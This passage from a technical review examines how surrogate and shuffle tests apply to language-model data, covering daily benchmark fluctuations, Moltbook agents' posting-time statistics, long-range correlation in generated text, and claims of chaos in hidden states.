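They do not report testing whether the changes exceed ordinary variation between runs. The two OpenAI models averaged 73 and 72 per cent. If each daily score varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of just one percentage point, the weaker model would score higher on about one day in four.

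The number of tests also affects how stable a model appears. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they can't process images, so they took only the 35 text-based tests. With a third as many tests, random variation would be about 1.7 times as large, other things being equal. Running the whole benchmark several times on the same day would give a baseline of random variation for every model.

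An earlier trial in July may show a real change. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75 per cent, on 26 July and fell back the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection, but a lower score is likely to follow a record one even if nothing changes.

GardenBench measures at the same hour each day, so it always samples a 24-hour cycle at the same point and cannot detect a daily rhythm. It could eventually detect a weekly rhythm, but the published data cover only two weeks.

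### A five-day check on GPT-4.1

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the server-load explanation in *Agents of Discovery*, but only as a side check. They built a team of AI agents that searched simulated particle-collision data for signs of a new particle. They repeated the task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, to see whether the date affected the results. Their standard design used 16 runs per condition.

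The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. The average results of the physics analysis stayed roughly the same. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which Diefenbacher and colleagues considered normal variation. They conclude that performance did not differ significantly between days, but they do not describe a formal test.

Response times changed without a visible corresponding change in the results, which is some evidence against a large effect of load on quality. But with 16 runs a day, a comparison of the weekend with the three weekdays would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.64 standard deviations of a single run. Tschisgale and Wulff reported a smaller full swing for GPT-4o, about 0.53 standard deviations of a single answer, so a rhythm of that size in GPT-4.1 could easily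 have gone unnoticed.

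## What do the posting times of AI agents show?

In the studies of daily rhythm, the researchers chose when to send each request. AI agents act without waiting for a request, and Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has produced large public records of when they act. Three early studies used these records to draw conclusions about how the agents operated, but none reports comparing an agent's posting times with randomised copies of those times.

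### Shuffling intervals and moving events

An analyst can randomise a record of event times in several ways, and each tests a different null hypothesis:

| What the analyst randomises | What the copies keep | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the gaps between events | Every gap | The order of the gaps carries no information |
| The time of each event | The number of events and the length of the record | Events occur at random moments, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) |
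| The starting time of each session | The timing of events inside each session | Sessions start at no particular hour |

Suppose the gaps between an agent's posts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 hours. Their mean is 3 hours and their standard deviation is 2 hours, so their coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.67. If the same gaps alternate instead (1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5), the CoV is still 0.67.

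The two records differ in their memory coefficient, which Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, introduced to separate two causes of bursts. For a single record it is the correlation between each gap and the next:

$$M=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{(\tau_i-m_1)(\tau_{i+1}-m_2)}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here τ₁ to τₙ are the gaps, m₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of all the gaps except the last, and m₂ and σ₂ are those of all except the first. M is 0.75 for the first record and −1 for the alternating record. The eight gaps have 70 possible orders, and only the first record and its reverse reach 0.75. An interval shuffle therefore gives a one-sided p-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

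Moving the events to random times gives a different result. If the seven posts between the first and the last are placed at random, the CoV is typically about 0.9 in a record this short, and 0.67 is not unusual, so a test based on the CoV would not reject random timing. The results are reversed for an agent that posts exactly every four hours. An interval shuffle cannot reject because every shuffle of the agent's gaps is identical to the recording, but moving the events shows that its CoV of zero is far too low for random timing.

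Goh and Barabási found that email, phone calls, web browsing and library loans were bursty but had little or no memory. The bursts came from the mix of very short and very long gaps, not from the order of the gaps. *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks* (2019) reports that M is typically below 0.1 for human activities and about 0.2 for earthquakes in Japan. None of the three Moltbook timing studies reports M, so they don't show whether agents' posting times have as little memory as human activity.

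*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) applies a permutation test to Moltbook data, but to the meanings of words, not posting times. The average autocorrelation of weekly changes in meaning was 0.167 on Moltbook, with a confidence interval well above zero. Random reordering produced similar averages (p = 0.41), because the average mostly reflected differences between words. On Reddit, a forum for people, the autocorrelation was 0.313 and did depend on the order.

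### Regular and irregular posters

Moltbook agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li reasoned that a timer should produce regular posts, and that a person prompting an agent by hand would break the pattern. The study covers 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days. Li calculated the CoV of the gaps between posts for the 9,838 authors with at least five posts and classified them as follows:

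| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The CoV ignores order, so these classes describe a marginal distribution and don't measure memory. The CoV can still be a useful label for automated agents, depending on how their timers work and how well the label agrees with other evidence.

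Lewis (2026) accepts in *Autoreflection* that posting at regular intervals indicates automation, but argues that irregular posting does not prove human involvement. An agent's posts can be irregular because it responds to mentions, retries after hitting a rate limit, or stops when a laptop shuts down or the user runs out of tokens. It can also start a run and decide not to post.

Calculations that are not in either paper show how much this matters. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, which counts as ambiguous, and would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

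A change of schedule can have a larger effect. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during Li's study. An agent that posted at every check, every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for five, would have a CoV of 1.12, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if it were fully automated. Its memory coefficient would be 0.96, so an interval-shuffle test would also reject the hypothesis that the intervals are in random order, but only because the schedule changed once.

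Five posts are too few for a reliable label, because they provide only four gaps. If the posts came at random moments, the CoV would fall below 0.5 in 13 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. With only four gaps, the CoV can never exceed 2, the threshold for the most irregular of Li's original five classes. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) examines this effect of record length and proposes an alternative measure of burstiness.

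### The shutdown as a test of the labels

Li had no posts known to be automatic or human-prompted, and relied mainly on an outage to validate the labels. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and operators had to reconnect their agents when it restarted. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. The 36.9 per cent figure does not match the 54.8 per cent in the main results. Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first.

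But the outage may have caused the irregularity. Li removed only gaps shorter than one second, so any author who posted before and after the outage has at least one very long gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before a 44-hour outage and seven days after it would have a CoV of 1.09. Authors who returned quickly would therefore tend to look irregular even if a timer controlled them, while authors who joined after the restart would have no such gap. Calculating the CoV separately for the periods before and after the outage would remove this problem.

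The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li's methods section puts the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, 68 hours later. But *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was offline by Li's dates.

Li also reports that 47.9 per cent of authors active from 3 to 6 February counted as autonomous, up from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown. Li attributes this rise to automated agents resuming before human operators did. This explanation contradicts the conclusion drawn from the first six hours.

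The outage is therefore weak evidence for the labels. A low CoV over many posts is still good evidence of a timer, but the 54.8 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of human influence.

Agents with known schedules would provide a better test. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, thirteen such agents ran for a week. Each completed about 400 sessions, but an uninterrupted 20-minute timer would have started 504, so even researchers' own agents may have gaps in their schedules.

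### Bursts of posts and comments

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in almost the opposite way, as a sign of automation, because the agents they studied acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. They combined posts with comments for the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of their 40-day study. The CoV was well above 0.7 for 99 of them, and their median gaps were under four minutes.

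The two interpretations are compatible if a timer starts each burst. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and writes ten comments, one second apart. The CoV of the gaps between its comments is about 3, although its behaviour is periodic. Li avoided this problem by excluding comments.

The memory coefficient of this agent is only −0.11. Nine one-second gaps precede each long one, and the coefficient captures little of that pattern because it measures only the correlation between neighbouring gaps. The correlation between gaps ten places apart is 1. For this reason, *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts* (2018) questions how well the coefficient measures structure in bursts. An analyst can still use an interval shuffle with a statistic that covers more gaps, such as the number of comments in the longest burst.

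Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the agents' actions followed a Poisson process, which would produce exponentially distributed gaps between actions. They fitted a single exponential curve to 545,833 gaps pooled from the 100 agents. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest difference between the observed and predicted shares of gaps below any given length, was 0.42, with a p-value close to zero.

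Pooling can cause a rejection even if every agent follows a Poisson process, because agents that act at different rates together produce more very short and very long gaps than a single exponential curve would have. Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because 26.1 per cent of the gaps were shorter than one second. An agent following a Poisson process would have that share of short gaps only if it acted every 3.3 seconds on average, or about 26,000 times a day. These agents averaged about 5,500 actions each in the entire study.

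The rejection is therefore convincing evidence against a Poisson process, at least for some agents. But D, like the CoV, ignores the order of the gaps, so it cannot show that one gap depends on another. Moving each agent's events separately would test the Poisson hypothesis without pooling, and shuffling each agent's gaps would test for memory.

### Posts by hour of the day

Price and colleagues studied 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days and tested whether they were spread evenly over the 24 hours. The chi-square statistic for this test is

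$$\chi^2=\sum_{h=1}^{24}\frac{(O_h-E)^2}{E}$$

where O_h is the number of posts in hour h and E is the average number per hour. If every post fell independently in a random hour, χ² would average 23 and exceed 35.2 only 5 per cent of the time. Price and colleagues obtained 23,807. They also tested the posts and comments of the 20 most active agents that had a lifespan of at least 24 hours, and all 20 rejected an even spread. The lowest value was 53.0, for a p-value of 0.0004.

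These p-values are too small because actions in the same burst do not fall in independent hours. If an agent acts in bursts of m actions, with each burst inside a single hour, then every O_h and E is m times the corresponding number of bursts, and χ² is m times what it would be if computed from bursts. With bursts of two or three actions, chance would produce an average χ² of 46 or 69, so the agent with 53.0 may have had no preferred hours.

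Shifting whole sessions corrects for this. The analyst splits the record into sessions wherever the agent was silent for longer than a chosen time, such as an hour. The analyst then shifts each session around the clock by its own random amount, keeping the timing within it unchanged, and recalculates χ². The shifts differ between sessions because moving them all by the same amount would only rotate the daily pattern.

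For example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions in ten sessions of 20, and each session falls within a different hour of the day. The sessions are spread as evenly as possible, but the χ² is 280, which would be overwhelming evidence of preferred hours in an ordinary test. Randomly shifting the sessions gives an average χ² of 460, because some land in the same hour, and never less than 280.

Bursts by single agents cannot explain the value of 23,807 for all posts, because each burst would need to contain about 1,000 posts. But 39 per cent of the posts came on 2 February, so one unusually busy afternoon could greatly affect the hourly totals. Comparing the hourly pattern on each of the twelve days would show whether the same hours were repeatedly busy.

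Many individual records are too short for that comparison. Lewis describes the agent void_watcher, which made 32 of its 34 recorded posts and comments within 8.3 hours. Even if it had spread them as evenly as possible over that time, χ² would be above 40, and an ordinary test would reject the hypothesis that it posts evenly across the day. Shifting the session around the clock would barely change χ², so a session-shift test would correctly show no evidence of a preferred hour.

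Even with more sessions, the timer alone could cause a rejection, because an agent that wakes exactly every four hours always posts in the same six hours of the day.

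## Do generated text and hidden states show nonlinear dynamics?

Posting times record only when an agent acted. The text it writes and the model's hidden states (the activations of its layers) are much denser records, with one entry per token. Researchers have found that model-written text has long-range correlations and that hidden states are highly sensitive to small disturbances. But a limited search found no study that compared either kind of record with copies that keep its linear correlations, so any case for nonlinear dynamics has to rest on other evidence.

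### Long-range correlation in human text

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures long memory by how quickly fluctuations grow with the window length n. They grow in proportion to n^α. With words in random order, α is about 0.5, so windows four times as long have fluctuations twice as large. At α = 0.7, the fluctuations are 2.6 times as large. According to *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, α is usually about 0.6 to 0.8 for human texts, and this range is robust across languages.

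The exponent doesn't show what causes the memory. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, tested whether correlations between word ranks could explain how topics cluster. They used 28 human-written books from Project Gutenberg (20 novels and eight works of non-fiction). After removing the 100 most common words and the rarest ones, they replaced each remaining word with a standard list of 300 numbers representing its meaning. They then found the 20 directions along which each book's words varied most. In *War and Peace*, for example, one direction runs from words such as "really" and "yourself" to "regiment" and "cavalry".

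Each direction gives a series with one value per word. Degli Esposti and Montemurro treated the highest 5 per cent of values as events and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between them. Independent events at that rate would have a CoV of √0.95, or 0.975. They compared each book with a word shuffle and with the Zipf-preserving surrogate, which keeps the word counts and the DFA exponent of the ranks:

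| Sequence | Average CoV of gaps | Average lag-1 autocorrelation | DFA exponent along the 20 directions, *Great Expectations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original book | 1.22 | 0.099 | 0.625 |
| Words shuffled | About 0.97 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| Zipf-preserving surrogate | About 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

The original had a higher CoV than both controls in all 560 combinations of book and direction. The marginal distribution cannot explain this, because all three sequences contain the same words and therefore the same number of events. The Zipf-preserving surrogate failed because words of similar frequency often have unrelated meanings. A version that matched the exponent after the common words were removed reproduced only 2.4 per cent of the extra burstiness.

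Degli Esposti and Montemurro take the result as evidence that related words recur in concentrated passages, such as the battle chapters of *War and Peace*. They do not claim nonlinear dynamics, and the controls could not support that claim, because both lost the autocorrelation along the directions of meaning, as the table shows, and linear correlation can make events cluster on its own. If the book also had a higher CoV than IAAFT surrogates of each series, linear correlation alone could not explain the clustering, but a change of topic between chapters still could.

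### Model-written text at different temperatures

The semantic burstiness study includes no model-written text, but other researchers have measured correlations in such text with different methods. Their results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The probability of choosing token k is proportional to exp(u_k/T), where u_k is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature. When two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

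Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*. He generated ten long texts at each temperature, in steps of 0.3, and measured how similar the meanings of words were at different distances:

| Temperature | Typical text | Correlation between words |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.8 | Phrases repeated in a loop | Periodic |
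| 0.7 to 1.0 | Readable, but without overall coherence | Falls as a power law over distances of up to about 2,000 words |
| Well above 1.0 | Nonsense, then gibberish | Falls exponentially |

The first two ranges overlap because Mikhaylovskiy tested temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 but nothing between them, so the boundary at 0.8 is approximate. Under a power law, the correlation falls by the same factor each time the distance doubles, so some of it survives over long distances. Under exponential decay, it falls by the same factor with every additional word and soon gets close to zero. In the Qwen texts, the power law fitted reliably at a temperature of 0.7 for distances up to 600 words. When Mikhaylovskiy extended the range to 6,000 words, the power law was not a clearly better fit at any temperature.

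Some of the longer texts also turned from gibberish into readable prose and back. Such a text is not stationary, so a surrogate test could reject its null hypothesis for that reason alone.

In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) measured how surprising each token was by the probability a scoring model gave it. They estimated the Hurst exponent, another measure of long memory, for articles by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Human text had an exponent of about 0.65. Larger models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) came closest to this at T = 1. Instruction-tuned models had higher exponents than human text at T = 0 and 0.5.

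A higher exponent does not necessarily indicate richer structure. Repeating text moves the exponent towards 1, and in this study, articles with higher exponents tended to be of lower quality. The type of prompt carried more information about the exponent than the temperature did. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner cut every article to 400 tokens and caution against applying their estimates to individual documents.

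Text compression gives further evidence of regularity. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written continuations of the same passages using gzip, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings. The models' text compressed more. The compression ratio of human text levelled off after about 20 sentences, while model text kept becoming more compressible. The gap was smaller between posts on Moltbook and Reddit.

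None of these measures can show that the dynamics are nonlinear. The autocorrelations and Hurst exponents describe linear correlation, which phase-randomised surrogates would reproduce. Compression depends on word frequencies as well as order, and stock phrases could account for even the part due to order.

### Disturbing a model's starting point

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) makes the most direct claim of chaos. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and used greedy decoding to remove the randomness of sampling. They added tiny random disturbances to the numbers that represent the prompt, ran the model from each disturbed start and measured how far apart the hidden states moved.

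In about 90 per cent of the pairs, both runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token, the distance jumped, and the texts diverged.

The jump occurs because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the two best candidates for the next token have scores of 10.00 and 9.99. A disturbance that raises the second score by 0.02 changes the choice, but the same disturbance would not change it if the scores were 10 and 8. Once the tokens differ, the model computes each later token from different text in the two runs.

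Jaca and colleagues also limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to:

| Attention window | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One token | The runs never diverged |
| Very short | They diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Long | They diverged after a delay |

With an intermediate window, the model produced enough identical tokens to push the disturbed prompt out of that window. This supports the explanation that attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, carries the disturbance forward.

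These experiments can establish cause and effect without surrogates because the researchers changed only the starting point, rather than inferring sensitivity from the order of a single record. The results are good evidence that a very small change can redirect this model's text under greedy decoding.

These results are weaker evidence of chaos, which requires the gap to grow exponentially however small it is at first. Jaca and colleagues did not see smooth growth, and their exponential curves generally fitted poorly. They say that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. With greedy decoding, a small enough disturbance would leave every token of a finite text unchanged, unless two scores were exactly tied. The continuous feedback experiments mentioned earlier avoid this problem because they don't select a token at each step.

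Jaca and colleagues also calculated how each part of the network responds to a small disturbance. Attention can enlarge it, and so can the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The normalisation steps counteract this growth. Across the whole network, a disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. They found similar results in a second model, Phi-4-mini. These results describe a single pass through the layers, so they don't show that a disturbance keeps growing from one token to the next.

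### Recurrence plots

Jaca and colleagues also looked for signs of chaos within single runs. A recurrence plot shows when a system returns close to an earlier state. It has a dot in row i and column j if

$$\|x_i-x_j\|<\varepsilon$$

where x_i is the hidden state at token i and ε is a chosen distance. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the run stayed close to each other for several tokens.

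Most dots were isolated at the first layer, but the last layer had many short diagonals of different lengths, and blocks where the text stayed on one subject. Lists and repeated templates produced stripes and grids. Jaca and colleagues compare the last-layer plots with those of the Lorenz system and interpret the short diagonals as stretches that start similar and then separate, as they would in a chaotic system.

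Linear noise with short-term memory can also produce short diagonals. If such a series changes slowly and two of its values are close, the next few values will often be close too. In text, a repeated phrase would have the same effect.

Recurrence plots depend on order, so surrogate tests can use them. Shuffling the states leaves the number of dots unchanged but breaks up the diagonals. An analyst could compare the number of diagonals longer than, say, five tokens in the recording with the number in shuffled copies and the number in copies that preserve the linear correlations. *Chaos in reason* reports neither comparison.

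### Correlation dimension and shuffled time

The correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of close pairs grows with distance. It starts from the correlation sum, the share of all pairs of states that lie within a distance ε of each other:

$$C(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Theta\big(\varepsilon-\|x_i-x_j\|\big)$$

Θ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. For small ε, C(ε) grows roughly as ε^D, where D is the dimension. Doubling ε doubles the number of close pairs if the states lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a flat surface.

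Shuffling the states in time does not change this sum. The sum includes the distance between every pair of states, so a shuffle only changes the order of its terms. For example, the states 0, 1 and 3 have distances of 1, 2 and 3 between them in any order. A shuffle test based on this sum would always give a p-value of 1.

The correlation dimension calculated this way therefore measures the shape of the set of states, which does not depend on their order. Jaca and colleagues found that the first-layer states resembled random vectors, while the last-layer states had a much lower dimension, which they call consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. But random vectors differ from hidden states in both distribution and order, and only the difference in distribution can affect this statistic.

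The paper's appendix shows that a low correlation dimension can occur without dynamics. It reports the correlation dimension of the model's vocabulary, a fixed table with one vector for each of about 150,000 tokens. This dimension was also substantially lower than that of random vectors, although the table has no order in time.

The last-layer pattern broke down when Jaca and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6. They take this as evidence of chaos that randomness suppresses. But sampling also changes which tokens appear and how often phrases repeat, and therefore the set of states.

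An analyst can make the statistic depend on order by joining each state to the next one before calculating distances. The series 0, 1, 0, 1 gives the pairs (0,1), (1,0) and (0,1), two of which are identical. Reordered as 0, 0, 1, 1, the series gives (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which are all different. The analyst should shuffle the original states before joining them, because shuffling the joined pairs would again leave the sum unchanged.

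### Correlation dimension of next-token probabilities

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) defines the state as a model's log-probabilities for every possible next token. If two states are close, the model predicts a similar continuation at both points, so a writer could in principle skip the text between them.

Most of the measurements come from models reading human text. On an encyclopedia article about Newton's philosophy, six models from different families all had a dimension of around 7. Over 60 long philosophy articles, the average dimension settled near 6.5 for models that predicted the text well. Single articles varied much more, from 3.3 to 8.3 with Qwen2.5-32B. The dimension averaged about 5 for computer code and 1.8 for short patterns repeated many times.

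Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that randomly shuffled texts typically have dimensions above ten. This number appears with a diagram that they label as conjectured, and no table of results supports it. Shuffling the words also changes the model's predictions, and so changes the states themselves. They do not report a shuffle surrogate, which would reorder the recorded states and leave the dimension unchanged.

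They also varied how much text the model could see. The dimension was about 3 with a context of one token, rose to about 8 at 32 tokens, and fell to around 6.5 with longer contexts. It was low even in the one-token case, where each prediction depends only on the current token.

One of their checks does depend on order. They joined three or five successive states, as in the example above, and found that the slope stayed similar at small distances. If the states had been independent draws, joining three would have roughly tripled the dimension, to about 20. Similar states must therefore often have similar successors. Repeated phrases alone could cause this, particularly because the estimate uses only the closest pairs, about 10,000 of the 200 million possible pairs in an article of 20,000 tokens.

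The measure can still help find poor-quality text without any claim about time, because this requires only that the dimension differs between types of text, whatever the cause. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had GPT-4o write normal, repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to the same 20 prompts. The normal answers had an average dimension of 5.0, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 for the other three types.

### Memory and synchrony in GPT-2

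DFA, unlike the correlation sum, depends on the order of the hidden states. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2-medium, an older model with 345 million parameters. They recorded 128 activation channels at each of 256 generated tokens and averaged the DFA exponents over the channels.

They also measured what they call metastability. After filtering each channel to keep its slow oscillations, they calculated how closely the phases agreed:

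$$R(t)=\left|\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}e^{i\theta_k(t)}\right|$$

where θ_k(t) is the phase of channel k at token t. R is 1 if all the phases match and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. Metastability is the standard deviation of R over time. Ugail and Howard interpret a high value as flexible coordination between channels.

They do not report shuffled or phase-randomised controls. The last two rows of the table are calculations that show what unrelated channels would give:

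| Condition | DFA exponent | Metastability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | 0.672 | 0.039 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 | 0.691 | 0.040 |
| Some attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 |
| Noise added to some weights | 0.717 | 0.040 |
| Unrelated channels, independent values | 0.57–0.60 | About 0.04 |
| Unrelated channels, lag-1 correlation of 0.25 | 0.70–0.73 | About 0.04 |

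The exponent for independent values is above 0.5 because the windows were only 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens long. For independent values with a variance of 1, the expected square of the fluctuation is

$$F^2(n)=\frac{n^2-4}{15n}$$

The −4 matters in short windows and makes the fitted line steeper. The exact result depends on how the analyst averages the windows, so the table gives a range.

All five measured exponents are above that range, so the activations probably have some serial dependence. But a first-order autoregressive process with a lag-1 correlation of 0.25 would give similar exponents, and its correlation falls below 0.01 within four tokens. Windows this short are not enough to distinguish such a process from one with long memory.

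The metastability values match those of uncoordinated channels. For 128 independent random phases, the standard deviation of R is √((4 − π)/(4 × 128)), or 0.041, and it would be slightly lower on average in a record of 256 tokens. Ugail and Howard combined both measures into one index, which was significantly higher for the reasoning prompts than for high-temperature sampling. That difference may be real, but it does not establish long memory or coordination between channels.

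### What a surrogate test would involve

The limited search found no study that applied IAAFT or similar surrogates to a language model's activations, token entropies or embeddings (the vectors that represent words or sentences). The closest match, *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026), uses phase randomisation, IAAFT and block shuffling on multi-electrode brain recordings to check whether a predictive model relies on structure over time and between channels. Its IAAFT procedure stops after five rounds, fewer than the seven in Schreiber and Schmitz's simulation, so anyone copying the method should check the surrogates' spectra.

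For hidden states, an analyst could apply the same random phase changes to every channel, which preserves the linear correlations within and between channels. A record of 256 tokens would probably be too short, because the standard tests had little power even on noisy chaotic series of 1,000 to 2,000 points.

Token entropy would be an easier place to start because it gives one number per token. Like waiting times, entropy can't be negative, so the test would need IAAFT surrogates instead of plain FT ones.

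## Where do surrogate tests fail because a language model made the sequence, and does re-running it help?

The null hypothesis of an IAAFT test on token entropies would be that they come from a stationary linear process whose output has gone through a fixed rescaling. Language models break these assumptions in ways that heartbeats and climate records mostly don't, because they respond to prompts, take their own output as input and were trained on text that already had structure. But a researcher can rerun a model from the same starting point, which nobody can do with the climate.

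### Structure across separate calls

Calls with fresh contexts share no text, so any structure across them must come from the service, the prompts or the clock.

Suppose a script starts at midnight every night and sends the same 100 prompts in the same order, five minutes apart. Prompts 13 to 24 are borderline requests, so the refusals cluster between 01:00 and 02:00. The record has a strong 24-hour rhythm, and a shuffle test would reject the null hypothesis, although the model behaves the same way all night.

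Sending the prompts in a new random order each night would reveal the cause. If the refusals move with the prompts, the rhythm came from the list. If they stay between 01:00 and 02:00, it came from the service or the clock. The clock can affect refusals directly, because a provider's software may add the date or time to the text that the model reads.

Some chat products also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so calls that look separate share part of their context.

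### A context that never recurs

Inside a single answer, the next token depends on everything the model has read and written so far. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as

$$y_{n+1}\sim\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n)/T\big),\qquad s_{n+1}=(s_n,\,y_{n+1})$$

where s_n is the context after n tokens, z(s_n) is the list of the model's scores for every possible next token, and T is the temperature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws the next token, y_{n+1}, from these and adds it to the context. Because the context grows at every step, the process never returns to an earlier state. If a phrase repeats, only the most recent tokens have recurred.

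Suppose a user asks for a list of ten items. The chance that the answer ends is almost zero after the third item and almost one after the tenth, even if the last few words are similar in both places. A stationary process can't behave like this, so a test may reject its null hypothesis just because answers have a beginning and an end.

We learn little about a model's text by rejecting a linear Gaussian process, because such a process isn't a plausible source of, for example, a ten-item list. Rejecting it is more informative for a heartbeat, which it could plausibly produce. A more useful null hypothesis for text is that each position in the answer has its own typical values and nothing else links them. We can test this with many answers to the same prompt, but not with one.

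### Patterns in the prompts

Patterns in the incoming requests carry over into the outputs. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of borderline requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and the two types arrive in alternating blocks of ten. Request type accounts for about half the variance in refusals, and nine out of ten pairs of neighbouring requests are of the same type. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore about 0.4, even if the model answers every request in a fresh context.

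The remedy is to shuffle only among requests of the same type. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly rearranges a model's stored records only within blocks that share a task type and context.

Broad request types may not be enough, since some borderline requests are much more likely to be refused than others. If the model is still available, the analyst can send each prompt on its own 20 times to estimate how often it is refused, then subtract that rate from the recorded outcome before testing for memory.

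In a real conversation, the prompts may also depend on the model's replies. A user whose request is refused often rephrases it, which produces another borderline prompt. Holding the prompt types fixed then removes part of the model's influence, because it treats the user's reaction as independent of the model.

### Correlations learned from human text

A model trained on correlated text will reproduce the correlations. Suppose a diary records sunny and rainy days equally often, and each day has the same weather as the day before 80 per cent of the time. A model that learns this pattern will write diaries with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6. A shuffle test would correctly find serial dependence, but that dependence comes from the weather recorded in the original diary.

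The natural control is human text of the same kind, measured with the same statistic. For example, a long-memory exponent of 0.7 in a chatbot's essay is within the usual range for human text, so it needs no special explanation.

### Exact loops

With greedy decoding, a model can start repeating the same few tokens and never stop. Suppose a record contains 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by a four-token phrase repeated 225 times. A shuffle test would give the smallest possible p-value, but the last 900 tokens contain only one phrase. FT surrogates of the looped part also repeat every four tokens, so comparing the two reveals almost nothing. It is better to cut the record where the loop begins and report separately how often the model looped.

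Sampling at a higher temperature lets the model escape a loop. Farid compares the loop to a well that a particle leaves only when random motion carries it over the side. The height of the side is the gap Δ between the scores of the token that continues the loop and its best competitor. At temperature T, the chance of escape at each token is roughly e^(−Δ/T). With a gap of 5, this is about 1 in 150 at a temperature of 1, and 1 in 22,000 at 0.5. Escaping within N tokens requires a temperature of around Δ/ln N, which for the same gap is 0.72 for 1,000 tokens and 0.43 for 100,000.

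In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, Farid found that escape followed this law and that the gap grew as the loop went on, then levelled off. Each repetition makes the phrase more likely to continue. The model's probabilities can therefore change while the text stays the same, so a looping text is not necessarily a stationary process.

### A repeating text over a chaotic state

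*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* gives a more extreme example of text that hides what the model is doing. The experiment uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector, x, in the place where the next token would normally go. It then calculates the probability of every possible next token. The program averages the vectors of all the tokens, weighted by these probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of x:

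$$x_{t+1}=\sum_{k}p_k(x_t)\,e_k$$

where e_k is the vector for token k and p_k is its probability. The "text" of this loop is the most probable token at each step.

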